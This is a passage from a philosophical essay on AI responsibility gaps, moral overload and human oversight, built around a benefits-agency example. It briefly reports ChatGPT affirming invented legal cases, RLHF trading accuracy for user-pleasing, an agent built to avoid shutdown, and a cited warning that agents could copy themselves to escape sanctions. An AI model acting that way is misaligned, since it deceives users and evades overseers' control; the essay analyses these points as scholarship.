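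People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they knew less and had less causal influence on the outcome. Surprisingly, whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups either. According to the paper's summary, the same was true of ratings of the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. The safest conclusion is that overseers with no real choice felt less responsible but did not clearly hold the developer more responsible.

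In the tenth flight, participants with six actions had no more power to prevent the crash than participants with one. If they felt more responsible for it, they were responding to the appearance of choice. However, participants with one action made better decisions in the first nine flights, so the others had probably crashed more drones through their own mistakes, which may explain part of the difference in how responsible they felt. The crashes were simulated, and the participants were not professional overseers. The researchers also did not ask about the organisation that deployed the drone, which might be the obvious party to hold responsible in a real case.

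Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, provided that a meaningful choice remains. Employers could easily misuse this lesson, and designers may be tempted to offer a "pseudo-choice" that changes nothing. Participants could always reject every action, for example, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting would not have saved the drone. The caseworker can click "approve" or "reject", and may feel fully responsible for what she signs even though she has no time to choose well. An agency that measured only how responsible its caseworkers felt might wrongly conclude that its oversight was working.

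### Letting the machine choose

If oversight can overload people like this, perhaps we should sometimes stop insisting that a human be responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues for this for tragic choices, where moral obligations conflict and sacrificing either leaves a moral residue. He imagines a doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Others would save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher, following Bernard Williams, replies that the obligation to the other patient remains. On this view, moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than of belief. We drop a belief when we discover that it was false, but when we satisfy one desire at the expense of another,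 we may still regret what we missed.

Danaher describes three ways people deal with tragic choices. They can pretend there is no conflict, which is comforting but dishonest. They can take responsibility and live with the consequences, which builds moral character but may expose them to harsh blame for a choice that had no right answer. Or they can let someone else choose, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. But delegating to other people shifts the burden onto them. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to.

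A machine could make the choice without suffering, at least with present technology. But people would gain little from handing over the choice if others still blamed them for the result. Danaher therefore concludes that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He would use a social insurance fund to compensate anyone harmed.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody sheds responsibility by delegating. In his view, hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher answers that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when making it themselves would have left them with a moral stain. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, so a responsibility gap in those cases is no loss.

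Danaher accepts that delegating tragic choices to machines would have drawbacks. People who delegate too often may lose the habit of moral judgement. Organisations may call an ordinary decision tragic to escape blame for it, so he wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before a machine takes over. Programmers may also have to state exactly how a machine should weigh competing values, which would make the tragedy more obvious. Danaher suggests that designers could sometimes leave the weighing opaque, but that is hard to accept in a public agency, where the claimant would have no explanation and no one to blame.

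His argument doesn't cover the claimant's case, because she met the rules, the system got it wrong, and the right answer wasn't tragic. The choice of which 21 files to read properly is closer to a tragic one, since each claimant has an equal claim to the caseworker's time. A machine could make that choice and spare the caseworker the guilt. But the time is scarce because of the manager's quota, and for Van den Hoven and colleagues, regret over unmet duties is what drives people to change the situation. A machine would feel no such regret, and people who no longer felt responsible for the unread files would have less reason to challenge the quota or ask for more staff.

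### How one decision can create both problems

A single decision by the agency could create both a responsibility gap, where there is too little responsibility, and an overload, where somebody has too much. Suppose the agency lets the system assess every file and has a caseworker sign the result. This creates a gap because the system cannot be responsible for its assessments and nobody can predict its individual errors. It also overloads the caseworker, because her signature makes her responsible for errors she didn't have time to find.

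By Matthias's standard, there is a gap because nobody has enough control over the thirteen errors that the caseworker signs each day. A tribunal may still blame her. We could call this a misfired imputation, meaning that people attribute an outcome to someone who doesn't meet the conditions for blame. Blaming her doesn't give her the control she lacked, so the gap remains, but it becomes harder to notice because the tribunal believes it has found the culprit. The claimant can still fairly ask the caseworker what happened, and she could truthfully answer that she had ninety seconds.

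However, overload does not prove that a responsibility gap exists. If the manager knew that ninety seconds was too short, Königs would say that the manager is to blame and there is no gap. The caseworker would still be overloaded if she were blamed instead. In Tempe, too, several people and organisations were at fault.

The connection matters most to an agency that tries to fix one problem at a time. Danaher, citing Elish, warns that rushing to fill a gap can produce a scapegoat, and the signature rule could do that. Removing the rule would relieve the caseworker, but if nobody read the files, fourteen claimants a day would wrongly lose their payments instead of thirteen, and no official's name would be on the decisions.

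## Do gaps arise because AI systems have nothing at stake in being wrong?

The caseworker who signs a wrongful stop may lose her job or lie awake thinking about the claimant's rent, while the system that recommended the stop goes on to process the next file. Some writers think this difference, rather than the loss of control that Matthias blamed, explains why AI causes problems of responsibility.

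The system lacks what we can call *self-directed epistemic risk*, which an agent has when being wrong would count against it and matter to it. This is not an established term. Writers have described the idea in other words, including "vulnerability" and "moral weight", and they don't all mean the same thing.

Suppose the caseworker finds that she overlooked a consultant's letter. She accepts that caseworkers should read such letters before stopping a payment, so she was wrong by her own standards. If the agency docks her pay, she also suffers a loss. If the claimant's anger makes her ashamed, she minds others' reproach. These three things often occur together, but they don't have to. Someone doing a crossword alone can get an answer wrong by her own standards without losing anything or facing any reproach. A shareholder can lose money through a manager's misjudgement without having judged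 anything herself. An official may lose a bonus over a mistake and not care what anyone thinks of her.

### From stakes to gaps

The argument that gaps arise from a lack of stakes combines ideas from several writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion:

1. To answer for a judgement, one must have staked something on it.
2. AI systems produce judgements without staking anything on them.
3. So AI systems cannot answer for their judgements.
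4. Organisations use these judgements in place of judgements by people who could have answered for them.
5. So we should expect more responsibility gaps, more accountability diffusion and more moral overload.

To explain why answering for a claim requires a stake, Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who makes a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who says that a pipe is made of copper, for example, ought to agree that it conducts electricity. Brandom's example of someone who can't yet make such a commitment is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of leaving. Adults who make careless claims may feel ashamed, find that others stop consulting them, or face punishment for malpractice.

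Sparrow and Flenady infer that machines can't make claims, because they can't be responsible for what they produce. They call the result a "testimony gap". A machine's output gives us no reason to believe anything unless one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation of why machines can't be responsible involves remorse. We tell remorse from mere irritation by looking at a person's face and listening to her voice, and they think the distinction would be meaningless for something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, and say that their argument works for anyone who already agrees that machines can't be moral agents. So we can't use the testimony gap to prove that machines aren't responsible, because they assume it from the start.

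A source of information also probably doesn't need to have anything at stake. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes a question about why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same one. Passengers can learn from either announcement that their flight is late, even if only the employee's is an assertion because only the employee has beliefs and intentions. The caseworker could likewise learn from a reliable system that a claimant has probably recovered, but if she wanted somebody to defend that conclusion, she would have to ask a person.

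In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in The Atlantic, MIT professor Roy (2026) makes the most direct case that language models have nothing at stake. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Roy argues that legal penalties and loss of reputation restrain speakers only because they continue to exist and can end up worse off for what they said. With a language model, Roy argues, there is no such speaker, so the usual stakes "have nowhere to attach".

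This matters most when the words are meant to bind somebody. Suppose the agency's chatbot tells the claimant that her payments will resume on Friday. We would naturally call this a promise, and a promise gives its recipient a right against whoever made it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a new kind of gap here, because such rights and commitments hold between particular speakers. The chatbot can't owe the claimant anything, so whether anybody owes her the money on Friday depends on whether the agency must treat the chatbot's words as its own.

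### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, offer the fullest account of how a lack of stakes could affect responsibility. They call knowledge and control a "red herring" because people often have less of both than we assume. In experiments they cite, people's votes were influenced by images of a national flag that they didn't consciously notice, and their moral judgements changed when they saw images of disgusted faces. People also invent reasons for what they did without realising they are inventing them. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such findings can be reproduced and how much they matter in everyday life. But if the findings are broadly right, Matthias's conditions would cast doubt on human responsibility too.

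Yet we still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant follow philosophers such as Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify doing so by its future effects. On this view, being a responsible agent is a skill that needs constant practice, like mountain biking, and not a condition that persists without effort, like lactose intolerance. Other people's reactions help us maintain the skill. A victim's indignation can make an offender ashamed, and that shame can make the offender more careful.

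Holding someone responsible works only if the person who did the harm is vulnerable to the victim's reaction. Machines aren't, and organisations often shield the people around a machine from those it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call the result a *vulnerability gap*, in which nobody is both in a relation of trust with the person harmed and exposed to her response.

They illustrate it with a diagnostic error that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one version, the patient's own doctor misses the diagnosis and can't say why, even with hindsight. Both still know that the doctor must answer for the error, and the patient's distress may prompt her to check her next difficult case with a colleague. In another version, the patient uploads his test results to an AI system. A medical professional on a team with engineers and data scientists occasionally checks a sample of the system's diagnoses.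 No one on the team has met this patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer to him.

Vallor and Vierkant then suppose that a single medic invented, built and deployed the system. She may not understand its mistake any better than the team would, but she must obviously answer for it. They conclude that the gap in the team's case came from the number of people involved, not from a lack of knowledge or control.

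This comparison also counts against blaming the gap on the machine's lack of stakes. The system has nothing at stake in either version, yet the gap closes when one person is behind it. Vallor and Vierkant can accept this, because their vulnerability gap is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines. They say bureaucracies and corporations have the same problem, and that AI worsens it by breaking up acts that used to express somebody's purpose. For example, an illustrator who would be mortified to be caught copying another artist may feel little shame when an image generator did the copying.

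Vallor and Vierkant also give the example of an airline help-desk employee. Ten years ago she could phone a colleague and plead a stranded passenger's case. Now software rebooks passengers and reroutes their bags, and she can do little except point people to an app. The passenger is furious but knows it would be unfair to take it out on her. Vallor and Vierkant think she suffers a moral injury too, because she can't help when the situation calls for it.

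But this employee *is* vulnerable to the passenger's anger. She isn't a fair target for it because she didn't cause the problem, knows nothing more about it and can't solve it. Those are facts about knowledge and control, so knowledge and control can hardly be irrelevant. The psychological evidence doesn't show that they are, either. A doctor who can't explain her misdiagnosis still knew that she was making a diagnosis, and could have asked a colleague. More plausibly, knowledge and control are not enough, and holding people responsible works best when they also have to face those they harm.

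The idea is still developing. CETEP (2025), a Prague-based project, announced a lecture in which Vierkant would argue that neither the AI nor any human component of the system faces "existential vulnerabilities" like those of ordinary people who must answer for themselves. That seems too strong for the benefits office, where the caseworker could lose her job. In the 2024 paper, Vallor and Vierkant claim only that people in such systems *rarely* occupy the right role. They say they have a diagnosis but not yet a solution. *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral project they supervise at the Centre for Technomoral Futures in Edinburgh, should run until August 2028.

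### Can a system that optimises follow a norm?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* also argues that AI systems lack something responsible agents need, though the missing thing is unrelated to feelings or losses. The paper distinguishes rules from norms. A rule is an explicit instruction, such as a ban on certain words. A norm, such as "don't assert what your evidence doesn't support", is a standard that applies even to situations nobody listed in advance.

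The paper argues that to be governed by norms, a system must treat some acts as forbidden, not merely as having a disadvantage to be weighed. It must also be able to halt when it is about to commit such an act, without first calculating whether halting is worthwhile. For example, if an aircraft's instruments contradicted one another in a storm, the autopilot would keep calculating from the nonsensical readings, whereas a human pilot would realise that something was wrong and stop relying on them.

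The paper mainly criticises language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. This puts everything people care about on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is normally worth 10, the model will still sacrifice accuracy whenever doing so earns 101 points for pleasing the user. The paper concludes that no such system can be governed by norms, however large it becomes.

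The paper gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were. According to the paper, the lawyers treated the program as a witness who would check before speaking, but it had only produced the kind of text its training made likely.

The example fits the argument, but the proof has two weaknesses. One is that points can be capped. If pleasing the user can never earn more than 10 points, no amount of it will outweigh 100 points for accuracy. A single score can rank any finite list of options exactly as an absolute prohibition would. One could reply that the system would still be weighing accuracy against other goals instead of respecting a prohibition, but that difference need not affect its behavior.

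A more serious weakness is that the proof confuses how engineers train a model with how the trained model works. The paper has to explain why people, who are products of natural selection, aren't mere optimisers themselves. Its answer is that evolution built mental mechanisms that now operate by their own logic, without calculating what would help our genes. But much the same is true of a trained language model, which answers a question using the weights that training produced, without calculating what score the answer would get. Whether these weights could amount to a commitment depends on what they do, which researchers can investigate. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* takes this more open view, and aims to provide a way to identify and engineer such commitments in artificial systems.

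Even if the proof succeeded, it would not support the argument from stakes, because an animal may have a great deal to lose and still be unable to follow a norm. The paper itself calls the responsibility gap a "mirage", because responsibility that the system can't bear stays with people.

### Who sets the standards?

An AI system can be wrong by its own standards only if it has standards of its own. Peter Kahl examines where such standards come from in a series of preprints, one of which asks who decides what counts as a good output and who may revise that decision. Kahl calls a system that adapts to its surroundings but can't revise its own standards a "maintenance system", however intelligent it looks.

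The benefits system fits this description. Its developer trained it on past decisions, so it succeeds when it matches them. If caseworkers used to ignore letters about arthritis, the system would score well by ignoring them too. It could detect a mismatch with those decisions, but not that they were a bad guide. In a sense, then, the system isn't wrong when it stops an arthritis patient's payment, and other people have to judge that it is.

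In another preprint, Kahl argues that agency develops because an agent has to remain a single authority over its own values while facing futures that can't all happen. The caseworker may have to choose between defying the quota and keeping her job. She will have to live with the result, and by choosing she settles which matters more to her. A program can plan and coordinate a long series of tasks under standards somebody else supplied without ever settling what matters more to it.

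This is an interesting account of what the system lacks, but it seems too demanding as a condition for responsibility. The caseworker can't revise the benefit rules or the quota either. Kahl (2026), in *Episodic Agency and the Epistemic Conditions of Responsibility*, holds that people exercise agency in the relevant sense only occasionally, when the norms they inherited break down and they have to take ownership of the terms on which they act. An institutional role can prevent even this. But suppose that on a quiet day, with no quota, the caseworker skips a file's medical letters because she wants a long lunch. She is still to blame, even though no norm has broken down and she hasn't written any new ones.

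Kahl agrees with *Agency and Architectural Limits* that people remain responsible, and calls the gap "largely a misdiagnosis" because responsibility belongs to those who control the standards. This is convincing where somebody chose the standards, as the developer did by deciding to train on past decisions. But Kahl also warns of systems whose standards have no identifiable author. A language model's tendency to read "no further treatment" as a sign of recovery might come from millions of sentences by people who never thought about disability benefits. We could still blame an integrator who didn't test for it. But if careful testing would have missed it, nobody set that standard or was careless in adopting it, which is much the situation Matthias described.

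### What is missing when the answer is right

Suppose the system correctly finds that another claimant has recovered, and the agency stops his payments. No one has an error to answer for, but Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that something may still be missing. When a judge imprisons someone or a doctor refuses a treatment, the person affected deserves to have a human being endorse that decision for him in particular and understand what it will do to his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision.

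If nobody does so, Susienka argues, we deny the person *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply as persons. Susienka avoids calling this a responsibility gap. There is no bad outcome to explain, and we know the decision was the job of the judge or doctor, who had a duty to this person and passed it to a machine.

According to Susienka, handing over such decisions also damages the people who do it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on somebody in front of her may start to ask whether the law is fair. If a program produces the sentence, fewer people will have a reason to ask. Keeping a human to approve the result may not help much, because people are reluctant to override a machine and their employers have little reason to encourage them to.

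Susienka overstates one part of the case by claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual from probabilities. If a drug helps nine in ten people with an illness, a doctor has good reason to prescribe it to the next patient with that illness. We can more plausibly ask the doctor to check whether this patient differs from the others in a relevant way.

A person can also bear the weight of a decision and still decide badly. A judge may agonise over a sentence that reflects her prejudices, and the defendant might prefer an accurate machine. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts could reasonably want an AI judge, and that using AI will sometimes be the best option overall, but claims that we lose something even then. The recovered claimant does seem to have some complaint if nobody considered his case. But a caseworker who spent ninety seconds on his file wouldn't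 have borne much weight either, so human involvement alone doesn't answer his complaint.

### Could a machine have something to lose?

The claim that AI systems have nothing at stake looks weaker once we consider what engineers could build. Developers already speak of "penalties" in training, but a penalty here is a number used to adjust the weights to make the model less likely to repeat an error. This correction doesn't obviously leave anyone worse off.

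An AI agent could also have a budget. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests bank accounts that deactivate when they run out, and cites Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, so nobody can deter them. Suppose the benefits agency gives an agent a fund of £10,000, deducts £500 for each wrongful stop, and shuts the agent down when the money is gone. If the agent is programmed to avoid shutdown, it may become more cautious as it approaches its twentieth mistake.

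In that sense the agent would have something to lose, which could be useful to the agency. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* requires nothing more, and treats debates about whether an AI "truly" has goals as a distraction from deciding which obligations it would be helpful to assign. But the claimant who asks why the agent stopped her payment would get the same reply whether the agent had £9,500 left or £500, because the budget lets the agency influence the agent without giving the agent reasons it could offer her.

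Memory matters more for Roy's argument, which assumes that there is no continuing speaker. Some newer agents run for long periods, remember their past interactions and adapt to them. Such an agent has a future that others could make worse, for instance by cutting off its network access. However, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that an agent might escape a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, as the owners of an indebted company may close it and open another. The paper proposes permanent identifiers to prevent this. If these identifiers worked, Roy's point would hold for an ordinary chatbot but not for every AI system.

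A bad reputation could also reduce demand for a system, but the loss would fall on its developer unless the system had interests of its own. If some systems do have interests, they could suffer losses in the full sense, and people would owe them fair treatment. The agency would then need to justify shutting one down after twenty mistakes. Interests would not be enough to make a system answerable for its mistakes, however, since a dog has interests and we don't ask it to justify biting someone. The system would still need something like the moral cognition that List requires.

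*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the view in its title and points out that writers on the responsibility gap mean different things by blame. Sparrow is asking about punishment and Kiener about answerability. If an AI system cannot suffer, it may be impossible to punish, but it might still be able to explain what it did.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people confer normative standing on one another as they keep track of who has committed to what, so the answer doesn't depend mainly on what is inside the machine. Brandom's example of such a status is being a good chess player, which requires recognition from others who are good at chess. We could therefore decide to treat the benefits system as having made commitments. But this wouldn't enable it to consider the claimant's objections or change its decision because they were good, and until it could, she would gain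 very little from its new status.

### Companies and careless judges

Responsibility doesn't seem to require feelings, since we hold companies responsible. If the developer had lied about its test results, most of us would blame the company as well as the employees who wrote the report, even though a company feels no shame beyond that of its members. List and Pettit's conditions for holding groups responsible don't include feelings either.

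A defender of the argument from stakes could reply that a company can at least lose money, and that its members can feel ashamed on its behalf. Vallor and Vierkant would say that companies are a bad model because they too are often out of reach of the people they harm. Mandi Astola proposes that groups should develop stable virtues, as individuals do. Vallor and Vierkant object that several organisations usually run an AI system together, without a shared identity, and that the staff of a well-meaning but heavily automated organisation may have only a sincere apology to offer. But if that is the problem, it affects every large organisation, and AI worsens it rather than creating it.

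A company can answer the claimant because its members can understand her complaint, discuss it and change what the company does. The benefits software has no such members, so the example of companies doesn't show that the software itself could be responsible.

Having something to lose doesn't seem necessary for responsibility either. A judge might be immune from lawsuits over her rulings, about to retire, and indifferent to what anybody thinks of her. If she sends a man to prison without reading his file, he can still demand her reasons, even though she would lose nothing if a higher court overturned the sentence. It would be absurd for her to reply that she isn't responsible because she had nothing to lose.

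*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) helps explain why, because it treats the demand for an answer as coming before any question of blame. The judge is answerable because she made a decision that calls for reasons and she can recognise that she had none.

| | Can be wrong by its own standards | Can suffer a loss | Minds reproach | Can answer for a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
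| Judge with immunity | Yes | Not over this ruling | No | Yes |
| Company | Yes, through its members | Yes | Only through its members | Yes |
| Dog | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| AI agent with a budget | Doubtful | In a limited sense | No | Doubtful |
| Benefits system | No | No | No | No |

In these examples, those who can answer are those who can be wrong by their own standards, whether or not they stand to lose anything or are sensitive to reproach. So answering requires a stake only in the sense of committing oneself to a judgement and being ready to defend or withdraw it for good reasons. AI systems like the benefits system can't do that, but this is very close to the familiar point that they don't understand or respond to moral reasons. Budgets and penalties wouldn't give them that ability, and an AI system that had it might be able to answer even with nothing to lose.

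### When does a gap follow?

Even if the benefits system can't answer for its recommendations, a gap follows only if no person staked their own judgement on using it. Before AI, the agency might have used a printed table that awarded points for each symptom and stopped payments to anyone who scored below a certain total. The table had nothing at stake, but that alone created no gap, because a claimant could demand reasons from whoever had decided to use it. Similarly, the head of the agency might study the AI system's test results, approve its use and agree to defend that decision before parliament. She would then be answerable for the decision even if she had taken every care.

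However, she was judging a policy. She decided that a system that gets one recommendation in twenty wrong was good enough, and never considered this claimant. The caseworker's name is on the claimant's file, but she couldn't form much of a judgement about the case in ninety seconds. The caseworker could lose her job over a decision that nobody really made. Vallor and Vierkant are right that this leaves the claimant without a proper exchange with anyone, and Susienka is right that this would be a loss even if the decision were correct. But it isn't necessarily a responsibility gap, because the claimant may be able to blame the manager who set the quota.

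The argument is even weaker for diffusion and overload. *Agency and Architectural Limits* describes how overload can get worse. AI produces work faster, so managers raise quotas for the people who check it. The checkers start looking only for superficial signs of quality, and managers see work flowing smoothly and raise the quotas again. This is plausible, but the overload comes from the quotas rather than from AI having nothing at stake. If a team of conscientious human assessors sent the caseworker 280 recommendations a day to sign, she would be just as overloaded, even though they all had jobs and reputations to lose. Responsibility can also spread across dozens of people who all have a great deal at stake.

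The existing evidence is indirect, and tends to favour Matthias's older explanation over Vallor and Vierkant's. An AI engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that it is hard to "point the finger at someone" because AI systems are probabilistic, which sounds closer to Matthias's view. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible than the other participants. The simulated AI had equally little at stake in every group, so its lack of stakes can't explain the difference.

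A better test would compare benefits offices that use the same system. In some, a named official would have the time and authority to review disputed files, and would have to meet claimants whose payments had been wrongly stopped. If those claimants got satisfactory answers as often as people in offices with human assessors, the machine's lack of stakes would matter little. If they still found that nobody could answer for what had happened, the argument that this lack of stakes causes the gap would look much stronger.

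Researchers could also replace the AI system with a printed points table of similar accuracy. The table has nothing at stake either, so if the argument is right, claimants should find it just as hard to get an answer. If they found it much easier, something else about AI, such as its opacity, would probably be responsible. If an agent with a budget made fewer errors but claimants found it no easier to learn why it had stopped their payments, that would suggest that losses can reduce a machine's errors without making anyone more answerable for them.

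## Can human control, or taking responsibility, close a gap?

One kind of patch would be to give a named official time to review disputed files and require them to meet the claimants. Another would be for somebody at the agency or the developer to come forward and accept responsibility for the wrongful stop, even though nobody was at fault. To judge either, we need to know what a patch has to achieve.

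According to Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, someone fills a gap by doing what we would want from a fully responsible person, such as apologising or paying compensation, although the leading theories do not make them fully responsible. Filling a gap in this sense does not produce a culprit. Da Silva thinks we should ask for it only if six conditions hold:

1. The harm is more than trivial.
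2. The gap was unavoidable, or there was good reason to let it arise.
3. Somebody is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it achieves something that responsibility is for, such as redress or an explanation.
5. There is a particular person or organisation whom we can fairly ask.
6. No acceptable alternative would achieve the same thing.

If a film-rental program occasionally overcharges customers by a dollar, for example, the harm is too small to justify the cost of correcting it. Fairness matters more in another of Da Silva's cases, where a licensing scheme requires someone to answer for a medical AI tool's errors. One of the development teams is chosen by lottery to pick this person, and its members vote for their least popular colleague, who had mostly assisted the others. This meets the scheme's requirement, but it makes that colleague a scapegoat.

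In the careful version of the benefits case, where everyone did their job properly, the claimant's rent arrears are a serious harm, but a no-fault compensation fund could cover them. Da Silva accepts that such a fund would leave the gap in place, but nobody would need to take responsibility just to get the money paid. The claimant would still need a person who can explain and apologise, and whom it is fair to ask to do so.

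### Meaningful human control

Good design could help ensure that there is such a person. The idea of meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons and has spread to cars, surgical robots and content moderation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of control. This version has two conditions.

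The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The agency could test its system by adding a consultant's letter to a file, which should affect the recommendation, and then changing the claimant's surname, which should not.

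A system can reliably track the wrong reasons. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) retells a story from Paul Scharre, who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. A small girl scouting for the Taliban spotted the team and radioed its position. Nobody suggested shooting her, although Scharre says the laws of war would have allowed it. A drone that followed only those laws might have fired, because it would have tracked the legal reasons and missed the moral reason not to.

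The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it. The name is a little confusing, because tracing in the drunk-driver example meant finding an earlier choice that makes someone responsible now. The two are connected, though, because a person who understood what a system might do is a natural person to hold responsible for deploying it.

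These conditions are too abstract for engineers to build from directly, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that are more practical. They developed the properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, philosophers and designers, and illustrate them with invented scenarios, so the paper suggests what to build without showing that it would work.

The system should first have an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car *can* drive itself. A moral domain also specifies what the system *ought* to do. The benefits system can score a claimant with a very rare illness, but the agency might decide that it ought not to score anyone whose condition hardly appears in the training data.

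People and AI agents should also have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. A caseworker and a system have incompatible representations of the same file if the system treats "no further treatment" as a sign of recovery while the caseworker assumes that a high score means someone has weighed the medical evidence.

A person's responsibility should be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system. This rules out making one caseworker the final safeguard on 280 files a day. The agency could cut the quota or hold the manager responsible for the files nobody has time to read.

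Finally, the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A record might show who approved the one-in-twenty error rate, and that this person knew some claimants would wrongly lose their income.

An agency that adopted all this would prevent many wrongful stops, and when one occurred, it would be easier to find out whether somebody had been careless. But even if the system responds to the right reasons as well as anyone can make it, and the officials understand it, it may still make a few mistakes. Those mistakes are compatible with meaningful control, because a system can respond to medical evidence in general and still misread one letter. This kind of control puts somebody in a good position to explain the system, but it doesn't mean she did anything wrong, so it doesn't solve Matthias's problem of finding someone to blame.

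### The power to say no

Another worry applies even when the overseer has plenty of time. *The decision no one authored* describes an "answerability gap", in which a person has full power to override a system and must answer for the result, but never exercises judgement over the framework on which the decision rests. Everyone knows who the responsible person is, so this differs from the problem of finding one.

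In one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' scenarios, job applicants record answers on video, and an AI system infers traits such as creativity and willingness to learn from their faces, words and tone of voice. The employer chooses a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who reach it. Suppose a recruiter can reinstate any rejected applicant and has an hour to consider each one. If she spends the hour checking whether an applicant's score was close to the pass mark, she may never ask whether a face can show willingness to learn at all.

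Philosophers distinguish accountability from attributability. Accountability in this sense, as *Owning Decisions* explains, concerns whether we may blame or sanction someone, and it requires knowledge and control. Attributability depends on whether an action expresses something about the agent. The recruiter knew what she was doing and could have done otherwise, yet the rejection hardly expresses her view of the applicant.

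*The decision no one authored* proposes authorship as the remedy. It also draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's criticism of "so-so automation", which displaces workers without making production much more efficient. The corresponding danger is that AI takes over evaluation without creating new tasks that strengthen people's agency.

The standards a caseworker applies should have an author, and she should be able to reach that person when a standard looks wrong. Kahl warned that an AI system's standards may have no author. Requiring every overseer to write the standards herself would be too much, since caseworkers never wrote the benefit rules.

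### Deciding before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which Kiener wrote with three colleagues, sets out what such an author would have to do when AI agents carry out long series of actions. If a person must approve each action, the agent is of little use, but if she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, the harm may already be done.

The paper's example is an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group, dealing with dozens of messages an hour. She could sensibly have declined any of the meetings it declines. Over a week, however, it mostly turns down students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising students and would never have approved this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

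Something similar could happen if the benefits agency used an AI agent to phone claimants and gather documents. Each decision to close a case after three unanswered calls might look reasonable until somebody noticed that many of the closed cases belonged to deaf people.

The paper asks the overseer to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. For the benefits agent, it might contain:

- **Purposes:** find people who no longer qualify, but give priority to not cutting off those who do.
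- **Limits of authority:** the agent may request medical letters, but may not stop a payment.
- **Considerations for unclear cases:** an illness or disability may explain why somebody has not replied.
- **Triggers for handing over to a person:** a letter is ambiguous, or closures rise sharply in one group.

She doesn't have to foresee everything. Much of the agenda comes from her role, since a research leader already owes her students time and an official already owes claimants a fair hearing. The agenda must also allow for exceptions, because a fact that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. After each period she examines the agent's conduct, looks for patterns she would reject, and revises the agenda. The people the agent affects should also be able to challenge the agenda.

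This requires the system to represent her reasons without reducing them to a crude list, keep records that she can read, and apply her revisions promptly. Machine-readable justifications would be useless to her, however many there were. The paper concludes that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if developers can't yet meet these requirements. Anticipatory oversight is therefore a patch only where the technology meets them.

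When harm occurs, the agenda helps sort out who should answer. If the overseer wrote it carelessly or never inspected the results, she may be to blame. If she did her part and the agent failed to follow the agenda, the provider has to answer. If both did everything properly, the overseer is still strictly answerable, in Kiener's sense, for harms her role required her to guard against. She is better placed than Kiener's lorry driver, who can say only that he took care, because the agenda lets her show the claimant which considerations she built in and why.

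The paper's claim to close the responsibility gap is less convincing. As with strict answerability in general, there is still nobody to blame when everybody did their part. The paper also leaves open who must compensate the claimant.

The benefits agency would also have to adapt the account, which covers one human overseer and leaves aside oversight by an institution or by several people. The agency could appoint one official, but legislation and the manager's targets would limit what she could write. The paper warns that documented agendas and inspections can give an appearance of control without the substance. An official who inspected a thousand agents once a month would be overloaded, just as the caseworker was.

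### Choosing to answer

Perhaps someone who has no control over a harm could still choose to be responsible for it. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post.

Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander was not at fault, her declaration can't make blame appropriate, any more than people can make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If she was at fault, she was blameworthy already and the declaration adds nothing. Da Silva uses the same argument, and thinks it would be ad hoc to introduce a kind of blame without fault just to solve this problem.

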